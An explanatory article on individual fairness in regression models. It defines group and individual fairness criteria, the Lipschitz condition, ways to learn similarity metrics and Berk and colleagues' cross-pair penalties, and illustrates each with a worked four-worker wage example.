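# Individual fairness in regression and how it is measured

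## Predicting a number for a person, and two meanings of fair

Individual fairness in regression requires a model that predicts numbers for people to give similar numbers to similar people. It is part of algorithmic fairness, a field of statistics and computer science that studies how rules learned from data can disadvantage people by sex, race or some other characteristic. Most work in the field concerns yes/no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, but many predictions about people are numbers, such as a wage, an insurance premium or the length of a prison sentence. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, note that practitioners often resist tools that recommend a yes or a no and prefer ones that produce a score, because a score leaves the decision to them.

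A *regression model* is a rule that predicts a number from facts about a person. To build one that predicts wages, an analyst gathers records of workers' schooling, experience and wages, and perhaps a qualification score. The recorded wage is the *outcome*, written y. The analyst picks a form for the rule, such as a base amount plus a fixed amount for each qualification point. A computer then searches for the amounts that bring the rule's numbers closest to the recorded wages, usually by minimizing the average squared gap between them. The number the finished rule gives for a worker is that worker's *prediction*, written ŷ. An employer can then apply the rule to an applicant whose wage hasn't been recorded, and errors in the prediction can cost somebody money.

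A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that should not put anyone at a disadvantage. In a real case similar to the wage example, Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, use records of 4,908 people from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a United States government survey of working lives. The outcome is income in 1990, and the sensitive attributes are gender and age. Deleting those two columns before fitting the model would not ensure fair predictions, because other facts in the data can encode the missing attributes, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For instance, a long gap in an employment record may strongly suggest a worker's sex.

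### Fair to individuals, fair to groups

*Individual fairness* requires that similar people receive similar predictions, so checking it means comparing people in pairs. *Group fairness* requires that some statistic of the predictions be equal across groups, and one can check this without examining how any particular person is treated.

Group fairness comes in as many versions as there are statistics to equalise. The most common is *statistical parity*, also known as demographic parity, under which predictions are independent of the sensitive attribute. For a yes/no decision this comes down to one comparison, the share of each group that gets a yes. A numerical prediction needs more. Agarwal and colleagues write the condition, in slightly different symbols, as

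Pr(ŷ ≥ z | S = s) = Pr(ŷ ≥ z), for every group s and every number z,

where S is the sensitive attribute. Pick any wage z at all, and the share of women whom the model predicts to earn at least z must equal the share of men. One useful consequence is that anyone who later turns the predictions into yes/no decisions with a single cut-off will say yes to equal shares of both groups, wherever the cut-off falls.

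Statistical parity guarantees equal group averages, but groups can have equal averages without statistical parity, as the *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) points out. The two are easy to confuse because averages are much simpler to compute. Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models*, list "equal mean" separately from statistical parity and from criteria that compare the groups' prediction errors. Other criteria fall between equal averages and statistical parity. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) requires parity only among people above some threshold, on the grounds that when an agency allocates subsidised housing, for example, what matters is who ends up near the top of the list.

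The other version needed here is *equality of opportunity*, under which predictions are independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same outcome:

Pr(ŷ ≥ z | S = s, Y = y) = Pr(ŷ ≥ z | Y = y), for every s, z and y.

Among workers who earned 30 dollars an hour, predictions for women and men must have the same distribution, and the same holds at every other wage. This report follows Scutari and colleagues in calling this condition equality of opportunity. Hardt and colleagues introduced it as "equalized odds", for outcomes of any kind, including continuous ones. They used "equal opportunity" for a weaker condition that makes sense only for yes/no predictions and covers only people with the favourable outcome, such as those who repaid a loan. Other writers call the general condition "separation".

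### Four workers and three models

A data set of four people helps to distinguish these requirements. Ana and Ben belong to group 1, and Cal and Dee belong to group 2. Each person's qualification score happens to equal their recorded wage, which could be measured in units of ten dollars an hour.

| Worker | Group | Qualification score | Outcome y | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
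| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dee | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Ana and Cal are alike in everything except their group, and so are Ben and Dee. These are the pairs to watch.

Model P favours group 1 throughout. Ana gets 2 where Cal gets 1, and Ben gets 4 where Dee gets 3. Its rule could be as crude as "predict the qualification score, and add 1 for members of group 1". The group averages, 3 for group 1 and 2 for group 2, are enough to reveal the bias.

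Model Q predicts higher values for group 1 at the low end of qualification and for group 2 at the high end. Ana still gets 1 more than Cal, but now Dee gets 1 more than Ben. These numbers can come from fitting a separate line to each group, so that an extra point of qualification adds 0.5 to the prediction in group 1 and 1.5 in group 2. The two advantages cancel, so both groups average 2.5. A test that compared only group averages would pass Q and fail P, although both models separate each matched pair by exactly one unit. The models are also equally accurate, since each is one unit too high for two workers and exactly right for the other two.

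In each group, Q predicts too high a number for one worker and the right number for the other, so its errors have the same distribution in both groups. Besides passing the comparison of averages, Q therefore satisfies the error-based criteria in Li and colleagues' list that require equal accuracy or equally distributed errors, though this might not reassure Cal and Ben.

Q does violate statistical parity in its full form. If the four workers are the whole population, half of group 2 has a prediction of at least 4 and nobody in group 1 does. At a threshold of 2 the advantage reverses, since all of group 1 reaches it but only half of group 2 does. Q also violates equality of opportunity, because among workers with outcome 1, the member of group 1 gets 2 and the member of group 2 gets 1. In *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020)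 warn about this sort of case, where checks built on averages can miss a difference in the spread of two groups' predictions. Q's predictions run from 2 to 3 in group 1 and from 1 to 4 in group 2.

Only some forms of group fairness are blind to Q. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) defines group fairness so that a model that over-values members of group 1 in some comparisons can make up for it by over-valuing members of group 2 in others. Under the paper's definition of individual fairness, every disparity counts against the model and cannot be offset.

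Model R predicts every outcome exactly and treats both matched pairs identically. It meets all the conditions so far, but it meets statistical parity only because the two groups happen to have the same recorded wages. If Dee had earned 5 instead of 3, a perfect model would predict 1 and 3 for group 1 and 1 and 5 for group 2, and would fail statistical parity. It would still satisfy equality of opportunity, as any perfect model must. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious defect of statistical parity, since a prediction that matches what actually happened hardly looks discriminatory. Scutari and colleagues are less sure. They reply that historical records often carry bias, and that a measure that rates a perfect copy of the record as fully fair will carry that bias into future decisions. The disagreement is about how far to trust y. R is more a reference point than a candidate because,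 as Berk and colleagues remark, perfect regression models almost never exist.

### From equal to similar

The complaint against P and Q rests on the old principle that like cases should be treated alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Plato's *Laws* and to Aristotle's *Politics* and *Nicomachean Ethics*, and adds its other half, that people who are not equals need not receive equal treatment. Economists who study how to divide goods fairly have a strict version, *equal treatment of equals*, which says that people with exactly the same relevant characteristics should receive exactly the same thing. This strict version is enough to fault P and Q, because Ana and Cal are exact equals.

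It is also a very weak requirement. If Cal's score changes from 1 to 1.01, the principle no longer constrains how a model treats Cal and Ana relative to each other. A model could make outrageous predictions and still satisfy the principle, as long as no two people matched exactly.

With yes/no outcomes, this weakness does little harm to tests that go by outcome, because many people share exactly the same outcome. Thousands of borrowers share the outcome "repaid", and an auditor can count how many of them in each group the lender had approved. In regression data, Berk and colleagues observe, the same value may not occur even twice. Equality of opportunity then becomes very hard to check as written. Testing it at an income of $41,237 requires several people from each group who earned exactly that amount, and the data may contain one person or none. The example of the four workers avoids this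 problem only because it gives every outcome to one member of each group.

One method for measuring the group criteria, from Steinberg and colleagues, doesn't need any two people to match exactly. It uses a second model to guess each person's group, which smooths over the gaps between people. If guesses based on the predictions alone are no better than guesses based on the groups' overall sizes, the predictions carry no information about the group, and statistical parity holds. Equality of opportunity holds if the second model guesses no better from the outcome and prediction together than from the outcome alone. The method gives each criterion a score from 0 (fair) to 1 (as unfair as possible). In a simulation where the two groups' predictions differed in spread, the score was 0.08 for statistical parity and 0.32 for equality of opportunity. In a simulation with no unfairness, both scores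 were within 0.01 of zero.

A drawback is that the measured fairness can depend on the second model, the classifier that does the guessing. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, trained 22 regression models on each of three data sets (law students' grades, crime in American communities, and medical insurance charges) and measured each model's fairness repeatedly, changing only that classifier. Replacing one simple linear classifier with another hardly changed the ranking of the models. Replacing a linear classifier with a more flexible one, a logistic regression with a polynomial kernel, could change it greatly. For statistical parity, the rank correlations between the two sets of results were 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. An auditor looking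 for the fairest of the 22 models could therefore get quite different answers from two reasonable estimates of the same criterion. This is evidence against one family of estimates, not against the definition of statistical parity, but it shows how much harder fairness is to measure when outcomes are continuous.

Individual fairness replaces "equal" with "similar". If Cal scores 1.01 and Ana scores 1, their predictions should be close, and the less alike two people are, the more their predictions may differ. This keeps the old principle from being empty, but somebody has to decide which similarities matter. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) points out that a consistency rule leaves everything open to debate if it doesn't state how to compare cases.

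One way to judge how similar two people are is to compare their features, meaning the facts about them that bear on the task. This is the usual reading, and it goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which introduced individual fairness to computer science. Its formal version, the Lipschitz condition, limits how much two people's predictions can differ based on the distance between them. The distance has to suit the task, and simply subtracting one person's features from another's will often get it wrong. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, whose features are very different but whose risk of a stroke may be similar. According to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), individual fairness has been less common than group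 fairness in applied work because such distances are hard to specify.

The other answer is to compare recorded outcomes. Berk and colleagues treat y as the true description of a person's merit for the task, so two workers are similar if they earned similar wages, whatever their schooling or experience. This avoids having to weigh youth against obesity, and it needs only a column that the analyst already has. Their pair penalty uses outcome weights, which make a pair count for more the closer its two outcomes are. The drawback is that this approach relies on the record, the issue that divided Hardt and colleagues from Scutari and colleagues above. If an employer underpaid some workers for years, the comparison treats their low wages as a true measure of their merit.

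Matching the four workers by outcome or by qualification gives the same result, because their scores and wages are the same. But suppose Cal's qualification score were 3 and the recorded wage still 1. Cal's closest match in group 1 would then be Ana by outcome and Ben by qualification. Model R predicts 1 for Cal and Ana and 3 for Ben, so it would treat Cal the same as the closest match by outcome, but put Cal two units below an equally qualified colleague.

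## The Lipschitz condition, which ties predictions to the distance between people

Dwork and colleagues expressed the principle of treating similar people similarly as an inequality. Their running example is an advertising network that tracked people's browsing and shopping and sorted them into 66 market segments. A credit card company used the segments to decide which card to show each visitor, which risked steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers.

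The inequality needs two distances. The similarity metric, d(x, y), measures how far apart two people are for the task at hand, and D measures how far apart two treatments are. If M(x) is the treatment that a rule gives person x, the rule is fair when

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y.

Mathematicians call a rule with this property Lipschitz, after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. In the original version, the rule gives each loan applicant a probability of approval instead of a firm yes or no. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their probabilities may differ by at most 0.1, whereas a firm cut-off could approve one and reject the other. The lender may use whichever rule serves its business best among those that satisfy the inequality, and linear programming can find that rule efficiently.

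The paper lists abuses that the inequality should prevent. One is redlining, in which a bank refuses to serve a neighbourhood because of who lives there. In another, a lender grants loans to the least qualified members of a minority, which gives the whole group a bad track record. The lender could do this while approving equal shares of both groups, so statistical parity would not expose it. A third is "reverse tokenism", in which a bank turns down one outstanding applicant from the majority so that it can tell rejected minority applicants that it also turned down someone better qualified. All of these require the bank to treat two similar people very differently, which the inequality forbids because it covers every pair.

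But the protection is only as good as the metric d. If the metric treats a difference in address as relevant, redlining satisfies the condition. Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it. They also prove that the inequality leads to statistical parity only when the two groups are close together under the metric.

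### One number per person

A regression model gives each person a number, so the distance between two treatments is just the difference between two predictions:

|ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ| ≤ L · d(i, j), for every pair of people i and j.

The Lipschitz constant, L, sets how much difference in predicted wage one unit of distance can justify. Dwork and colleagues fix L at 1 and include any scaling in the metric.

Regression doesn't need a lottery, because numerical predictions can already vary gradually from person to person. However, Dwork and colleagues show that their condition still holds after any later processing of the lottery's result, and the version for numbers has no such guarantee. Two workers with predictions of 2.49 and 2.51 have been treated almost the same, but if an employer interviews only those above 2.5, only one of them gets an interview. Statistical parity, by contrast, still holds after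 any cut-off is applied.

For the four workers, we measure the distance between two people as the difference between their qualification scores, and we set L to 1. The table gives the difference in predictions for each of the six pairs.

| Pair | Distance (and limit) | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Cal | 0 | 1 (too large) | 1 (too large) | 0 |
| Ben and Dee | 0 | 1 (too large) | 1 (too large) | 0 |
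| Ana and Ben | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cal and Dee | 2 | 2 | 3 (too large) | 2 |
| Ana and Dee | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben and Cal | 2 | 3 (too large) | 2 | 2 |

P and Q each fail on three pairs, and R passes on all six. Two of Q's failures come from its opposite advantages, which cancel in the group averages. The third is between Cal and Dee, who are both in group 2. The condition doesn't use group membership, and this pair fails because Q's predictions rise too steeply with qualification in that group.

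Some versions of the condition, such as the one in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), allow a little slack above the limit so that trivial differences between near-identical people don't count. The slack has to be small. Every violation in the table exceeds its limit by exactly 1, so both models would satisfy the condition with a slack of 1.

### Choosing the constant and the radius

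If L were raised to 1.5, the gap between Ben and Cal under P and the one between Cal and Dee under Q would satisfy the condition. The matched pairs would fail at any L, because any multiple of zero is zero. Real data may contain no exact matches, though, and then any model satisfies the condition if L is large enough, as *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) points out for finite data sets. Calling a model "Lipschitz" therefore tells the reader almost nothing unless L is specified.

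A constant can also be too small. At L = 0.5, predictions for workers two points apart may differ by at most 1, and R fails on four of the six pairs even though it predicts every wage exactly. The most accurate model that passes would predict 1.5 for Ana and Cal and 2.5 for Ben and Dee. At L = 0, everyone must get the same prediction. A model that does this satisfies the condition under any constant and any metric, so a pass means little unless the model's accuracy is reported too.

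The condition so far is *global*, meaning it covers all pairs. *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning* (2024) notes that enforcing it on every pair can make a model less accurate. The *local* version checks only pairs whose distance is at most some radius τ. With τ = 1, only two pairs remain, Ana with Cal and Ben with Dee. P and Q fail on both pairs, and R passes for any constant.

Zhao and Ng (2026) argue in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* that even a local check can be too strict, because a few difficult pairs may force large changes on the whole model. They instead compare each person with an average of similar people. They warn that a very small radius leaves many people with nobody to compare them to, while a very large one compares people who aren't meaningfully similar. This applies to both approaches.

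*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) separates the local Lipschitz condition from a simpler threshold rule, under which predictions for any two people within the radius may differ by at most a fixed tolerance. The Lipschitz condition also assumes that the permitted gap should halve when the distance between two people halves. That assumption may be sensible, but someone who has judged only which gaps are acceptable between similar people hasn't agreed to it.

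Local limits also constrain people who are further apart than the radius. Suppose three more workers had scores of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, between Ana's 1 and Ben's 3. With a radius of 0.5 and L = 1, the local limit doesn't apply to Ana and Ben directly. But each of the four steps between them allows a difference of at most 0.5, so their predictions can't differ by more than 2, which is also the global limit. Shah's analysis relies on the fact that the shortest chain between two people determines how far apart their predictions can be. When the distance comes from a single score, the local version is looser than the global one only where there are gaps between scores wider than the radius.

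### Turning verdicts into a score

The condition gives a verdict on each pair, and 1,000 people make 499,500 pairs. An auditor who wants to compare models has to boil the verdicts down to a number, and there are several ways to do it:

- **Share of violating pairs:** the proportion of pairs with |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ| > L · d(i, j).
- **Average excess:** the mean over all pairs of max(0, |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ| − L · d(i, j)).
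- **Worst ratio:** the largest value of |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ| / d(i, j), which is also the smallest constant at which the model would pass.

*Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the share and the average excess for models that perform several tasks at once. The same arithmetic works for pairs of people in one task.

In the table above, P and Q have the same result on every measure. For each, half the pairs violate the condition, the average excess is 0.5, and the worst ratio is infinite because of the matched pairs. Now suppose that Cal's qualification score were 2 and Dee's were 4.5, with every prediction unchanged.

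| Measure (L = 1) | Model P | Model Q | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of violating pairs | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | P |
| Average excess | 0.33 | 0.25 | Q |
| Worst ratio | 3 | 2 | Q |

P has only one violation, but it is large. Ben and Cal are one point apart, and their predictions differ by 3. Q has two milder violations. Whether one serious violation is worse than two milder ones is a moral question, and an auditor answers it by choosing a measure, perhaps without noticing. None of the measures counts Ana and Cal as a violation, even though Cal is now better qualified than Ana and still gets a lower prediction, because the condition limits only the size of a difference, not its direction.

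The worst ratio and the average excess can also rank cases differently. A difference of 0.05 between the predictions for two people who are 0.01 apart has a ratio of 5, while a difference of 3 for two people one point apart has a ratio of 3, though few people would call the first case more serious.

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, define a model as fair if at most a fraction α of random pairs exceed the limit by more than a small slack. They chose this definition because a model can satisfy the strict condition on every pair in its training data and still break it for new people, whereas a low share of violations in a large enough sample carries over, with high probability, to the population. To estimate the share, they place each person in only one pair, since pairs with a person in common are not independent.

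Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that this leaves small groups unprotected. In a population of 1,000, only about 4% of pairs involve at least one member of a given group of 20. If α is 5%, a model can mistreat all 20 relative to everyone else and still pass.

A low share of violations can also come from predictions that barely differ between people. Shah trained a model on COMPAS, a set of records of American criminal defendants, to give each defendant a risk score between 0 and 1. About 22% of the pairs checked had differences above the tolerance. Shah then moved every score toward 0.5, leaving a tenth of its original distance. Violations fell to zero, and accuracy stayed at 68.1% because no score crossed the cut-off of 0.5. But the average squared error rose from 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 of a model that gives everyone 0.5. Retraining the model with tighter tolerances cut violations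 to 3.4% while keeping more of the information in the scores. Accuracy fell to 67.2%, and the squared error rose only to 0.218.

Ding and colleagues describe another way a model can get an undeservedly good fairness score. Auditors of neural networks sometimes derive the tolerance from the model's own internal representation of the data. A model that spreads its representations further apart then gets a looser tolerance, so it can score better than another model without treating people more consistently. Auditors can avoid this by fixing one tolerance before they compare any models.

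Shah's work also suggests a score with a more direct meaning, the smallest change to the predictions that would make every pair pass. If we measure that change by the largest move in any one person's prediction, the score is half the largest excess, after accounting for the limits that chains of people impose. With the original qualification scores and L = 1, the largest excess is 1 for both P and Q, so no prediction has to move by more than 0.5. Both models get the same repaired predictions, 1.5 for Ana and Cal and 3.5 for Ben and Dee. All four are 0.5 too high, but the condition can't detect this because it compares predictions only with one another, not with the recorded wages.

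### Where the similarity metric comes from

Qualification scores are a convenient way to measure distance between four imaginary workers, but with real workers, somebody has to decide how a year of experience compares with a diploma. Dwork and colleagues called access to the metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They offered only partial models, such as credit scores, admissions formulas that combine grades with test results, and a cardiology system that finds patients similar to a given one.

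In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) propose asking experts whether two people are equally deserving instead of asking for the distance between them. They argue that experts can often judge the former but can rarely say how similar two people are. Their example is academic hiring. Successful researchers in programming languages tend to have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, so an experienced recruiter may consider two candidates equals despite very different citation counts.

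Lahoti and colleagues record such judgements in a *fairness graph*, a network that links pairs of people who deserve similar treatment. Experts can judge pairs directly or sort people into classes of equal merit. When groups are too different to compare, experts rank each group separately, and the method links people in the same part of their group's ranking, such as the top tenth. The method then learns a new description of each person that keeps people with similar data close together and pulls linked people towards each other. Any ordinary model can use these descriptions. Experts need to judge only a sample of the training data.

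Ranking within groups would link Ana with Cal and Ben with Dee, even if Cal and Dee had much lower qualification scores, because only the order within each group counts. The method assumes that the top tenth of one group deserves the same as the top tenth of the other. That is a sensible correction if the scores are biased against group 2, but a mistake if they aren't. The graph also shows only whether two people are linked, not how similar they are, so it can't supply the d(i, j) that the Lipschitz condition needs.

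*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) aims to learn the distances between people. It relies on a fair-minded human arbiter, who can recognise fairness without being able to describe it. The arbiter mostly answers relative questions, such as whether person a is closer to b or to c, but also has to give a numerical value for some distances.

People also disagree about which facts the metric may use. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes an experiment to settle this for tools that predict reoffending. Crowdworkers see pairs of defendants whom a candidate metric rates as highly similar but who have very different risk scores, and say whether the difference is fair. If the metric is good, they should usually say it is unfair. If they accept the differences significantly more often when the metric includes race than when it leaves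 out all disputed features, race doesn't belong in the metric.

### Learning distances from "is i more like j or k?"

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, recover a full metric from relative questions alone, and they allow for wrong answers. They assume that the true metric is a *Mahalanobis distance*:

d(i, j) = √((xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ K (xᵢ − xⱼ)).

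Here xᵢ is the list of person i's features, and K is a square table of weights. In a simple case, K weights each squared difference separately. For example, if d² is the squared difference in qualification plus 0.04 times the squared difference in years of experience, five years count as much as one qualification point. K can also weight the product of two differences, so if research field is a feature, a machine learning researcher with 3,000 citations can be at distance zero from a programming languages researcher with 1,000. But the same adjustment of 2,000 citations then applies at every level of success, a restriction that a fairness graph doesn't have.

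The answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons with errors. When someone asks whether i is more like j or k,

Pr(the answer is k) = exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))].

Suppose people are asked whether Ana is more like Ben or Cal, and qualification is the only feature. The squared distances are 4 and 0, so the answer is "Cal" with probability 0.98. If Ben and Cal were equally far from Ana, each answer would have probability 0.5. The size of the estimated distances therefore depends on how consistently people answer. A careless panel would say "Cal" less often, and the method would underestimate the distance between Ana and Ben. With L fixed, smaller distances mean stricter limits, so a careless panel would make the audit stricter.

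The algorithm begins with a rough estimate of K. It sets aside the tenth of people with the most extreme features, then considers each remaining person i in turn. It treats each answer about whether j or k is further from i as a match won by the further person. Rank Centrality, an existing ranking method, then simulates a random walk that drifts towards the winners, so it spends more time on people who are far from i. The logarithm of the time spent on each person gives their squared distance from i, apart from an unknown constant. Repeating this for everyone produces a table of estimated distances between all pairs. The algorithm subtracts the row and column averages to remove the unknown constants, then uses an eigenvector calculation to recover K from the table and the features.

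Gradient descent then refines the estimate. The algorithm writes K as AAᵀ, where A has only a few columns, on the assumption that a few combinations of features determine similarity. It adjusts A in small steps to reduce

loss(A) = the average over all answers of log(1 + exp(−y · [d²(i, j) − d²(i, k)])),

where y is 1 if the answer was k and −1 if it was j. The loss is small when the metric makes the recorded answers probable. Starting from an arbitrary point, gradient descent has no guarantee of reaching the best A quickly, because the loss is not convex: its surface is not a single bowl. Near the true matrix it does behave like one, apart from rotations of A that leave the distances unchanged. The rough estimate is there to put the starting point inside that region.

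Olson and colleagues prove that with n people and T steps, the error in K is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n, with high probability. The first term quickly becomes negligible as T grows, and doubling the number of people halves the second. The proof assumes that the metric is a Mahalanobis distance, that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that extreme feature values are rare, and that the panel answers a fixed fraction of all possible questions. The last assumption requires many answers, because the number of possible questions grows with the cube of n. The experiments used half of them, which for 120 people is about 840,000 questions, or over 2,300 hours at ten seconds each. Fewer answers might well be enough, since K has far fewer unknowns, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

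Olson and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine artificial data sets and five real ones, covering employment, moving house, credit card default, diabetes and crime. For each, they drew a random "true" metric, simulated all the answers by computer, and ran the algorithm for 200 steps, which brought the learned metric close to the true one. They then trained a neural network to be fair under the learned metric and checked its fairness under the true one.

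How much the learned metric changes the result depends on the fairness measure. The worst ratio under the learned metric differed from the worst ratio under the true metric by more than 10% on eight of the 14 data sets. For credit card default it was 2.47 under the learned metric and 0.95 under the true one, so an audit with L = 1 that used the learned metric would have wrongly failed the model. Olson and colleagues consider the worst ratio too erratic, since it depends on a single pair and a tiny error in a small distance can change it greatly. They prefer a measure that looks, for each person, for a comparable point where the model does much worse, divides the error there by the original error, and averages these ratios. A fair model scores about 1. The two metrics gave scores within 1% of each other on 13 data sets and differed by 6% on the crime data. An average is steadier than a maximum,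 but it can hide a single person whom the model treats badly.

Real people may not answer as the simulated panel did. Shah asked ten annotators to judge whether defendants were similar, using 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white ones, with race left off the profiles. Their agreement was 0.55 and 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Then 60 other people, half of them Black and half white, judged whether particular differences in risk score between similar defendants were acceptable. Agreement was lower, at 0.40 and 0.43. The median respondent's tolerance was 0.039 in the Black panel and 0.063 in the white panel, so a difference of 0.05 would be acceptable by the white panel's median but not by the Black panel's. The study was too small to establish that the two populations differ.

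## The penalty on pairs from different groups

Every version of the Lipschitz condition needs a similarity metric, and the people who could supply one often disagree. Berk and colleagues avoid the problem by judging similarity from the recorded outcomes. They also replace the limit on each pair with a single number, the *pair penalty*, which they calculate by assigning a penalty to every difference between two predictions and averaging the results.

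The average covers only *cross pairs*, meaning pairs of people from different groups, such as Ana and Cal. If group 1 has n₁ members and group 2 has n₂, there are n₁n₂ cross pairs, and the penalty is

f₁ = (1 / n₁n₂) · Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) · (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over every person i in group 1 and every person j in group 2.

The last factor is the squared difference between the two predictions. Squaring removes the sign, so the penalty is the same whichever person gets the higher prediction. It also gives large differences disproportionate weight, so one pair of predictions 2 apart adds as much to the penalty as four pairs 1 apart. The penalty has no threshold, so even a small difference that the Lipschitz condition would allow adds a little to it.

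The factor d(yᵢ, yⱼ) is the *outcome weight*, which sets how much the pair counts. Berk and colleagues assume only that this weight is never negative and that it decreases as the two outcomes move apart. The similarity metric d(i, j) uses the same letter, but it is a distance, so it increases as two people become less alike.

The weight has to fall as the gap in outcomes grows because people with different outcomes should usually get different predictions. Dee earned 3 and Ana earned 1, so an accurate model must predict more for Dee. If every pair had the same weight, the penalty would treat this difference in predictions the same as an equal difference between Ana and Cal, who earned the same. A weight that rose with the gap in outcomes would penalize the difference between Dee and Ana even more, although Scutari and colleagues use such a weight as an example when they adapt the penalty.

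### How close counts as similar

For numerical outcomes, Berk and colleagues choose

d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²),

after rescaling the outcomes to have a standard deviation of 1. Two people with the same outcome have a weight of 1. The weight is 0.78 if their outcomes are half a standard deviation apart, 0.37 at one standard deviation and 0.018 at two.

The rescaling affects who counts as similar. Two workers whose wages differ by $10 an hour have a weight of 0.37 if the standard deviation of wages is $10 an hour, and 0.78 if it is $20. Adding a few very high earners to a data set can therefore make the other workers count as more similar without any change in their wages.

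For yes/no outcomes, the weight is 1 if the two labels are equal and 0 otherwise, so a borrower who repaid is compared only with borrowers in the other group who also repaid.

The four workers' wages already have a standard deviation of 1, so they need no rescaling. For each cross pair, the table gives the weight and the group 1 member's prediction minus the group 2 member's prediction.

| Cross pair | Outcome weight | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
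|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Cal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben and Dee | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ana and Dee | 0.0183 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Ben and Cal | 0.0183 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

For model P, which adds 1 for everyone in group 1, the penalty is

f₁ = [1 · 1² + 1 · 1² + 0.0183 · (−1)² + 0.0183 · 3²] / 4 = 0.546.

The same calculation gives 0.537 for Q, which favours each group once, and 0.037 for R, which predicts every wage exactly. The two matched pairs together contribute 0.5 to each of P's and Q's scores. The largest difference in the table, between Ben and Cal under P, adds only 0.04 because their wages are far apart. So f₁ is nearly the same for P, which always favours group 1, as for Q.

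The size of f₁ also depends on the share of cross pairs with similar outcomes, because the formula divides by the total number of cross pairs, including those with almost no weight. Suppose there were ten wage levels, from 1 to 19 in steps of 2, with one worker from each group at every level. If a model again added 1 for everyone in group 1, each worker in group 2 would be as badly off as under P, but f₁ would be about 0.12 instead of 0.546. A lower f₁ in one data set than in another therefore doesn't necessarily mean fairer treatment.

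*Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (Do, Putzel and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty closely related to f₁ that reduces this problem. It sorts numerical outcomes into bands with equal numbers of people, each including someone from every group, and averages the squared differences within each band before combining the bands. In the example with ten wage levels, if each level had its own band, every band would have an average of 1, the same as with two levels. The drawback is that two workers on either side of a boundary don't count as similar, however close their wages.

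### Averaging before squaring

The second penalty from Berk and colleagues measures group fairness. It contains the same differences and weights, but it averages first and squares afterwards:

f₂ = [(1 / n₁n₂) · Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) · (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)]².

The differences now keep their signs, so an advantage for group 1 in one pair can cancel an advantage for group 2 in another. Under P, the weighted differences average 0.509, which gives f₂ = 0.259. Under Q, they cancel completely, so f₂ is 0, the same as for the perfect model R. Swapping Ben's and Dee's predictions turns P into Q, which removes all the unfairness that f₂ can measure but lowers f₁ by less than 2%.

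If no weight is greater than 1, f₂ can never exceed f₁ for the same model, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares (Jensen's inequality). Group fairness is therefore the easier of the two standards to meet, at least on the data used for the calculation.

If all the weights equal 1, f₂ is the squared gap between the groups' average predictions, which is 1 for P and 0 for Q. Weights that fall as the outcomes in a pair move further apart make f₂ a better test when the groups' outcomes differ. In the earlier variation where Dee earned 5, a perfect model failed statistical parity. Its average predictions for the two groups differ by 1, so f₂ with equal weights is 1. With exponential weights, f₂ is practically zero, because the one pair with equal outcomes gets equal predictions and the small contributions from Ben's two pairs cancel.

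Berk and colleagues also define a *hybrid* penalty for yes/no outcomes, which lets differences cancel only among people with the same label:

f₃ = (average of ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ over cross pairs where both labels are "yes")² + (the same average where both are "no")².

If we label a wage of 3 "high" and a wage of 1 "low", model Q no longer avoids a penalty. f₃ squares Ben's disadvantage of 1 relative to Dee and Ana's advantage of 1 over Cal separately, then adds the squares to get 2. P also scores 2, and R scores 0. An analyst can give the two labels different weights, for instance if unequal treatment of people who repaid their loans seems worse than unequal treatment of defaulters.

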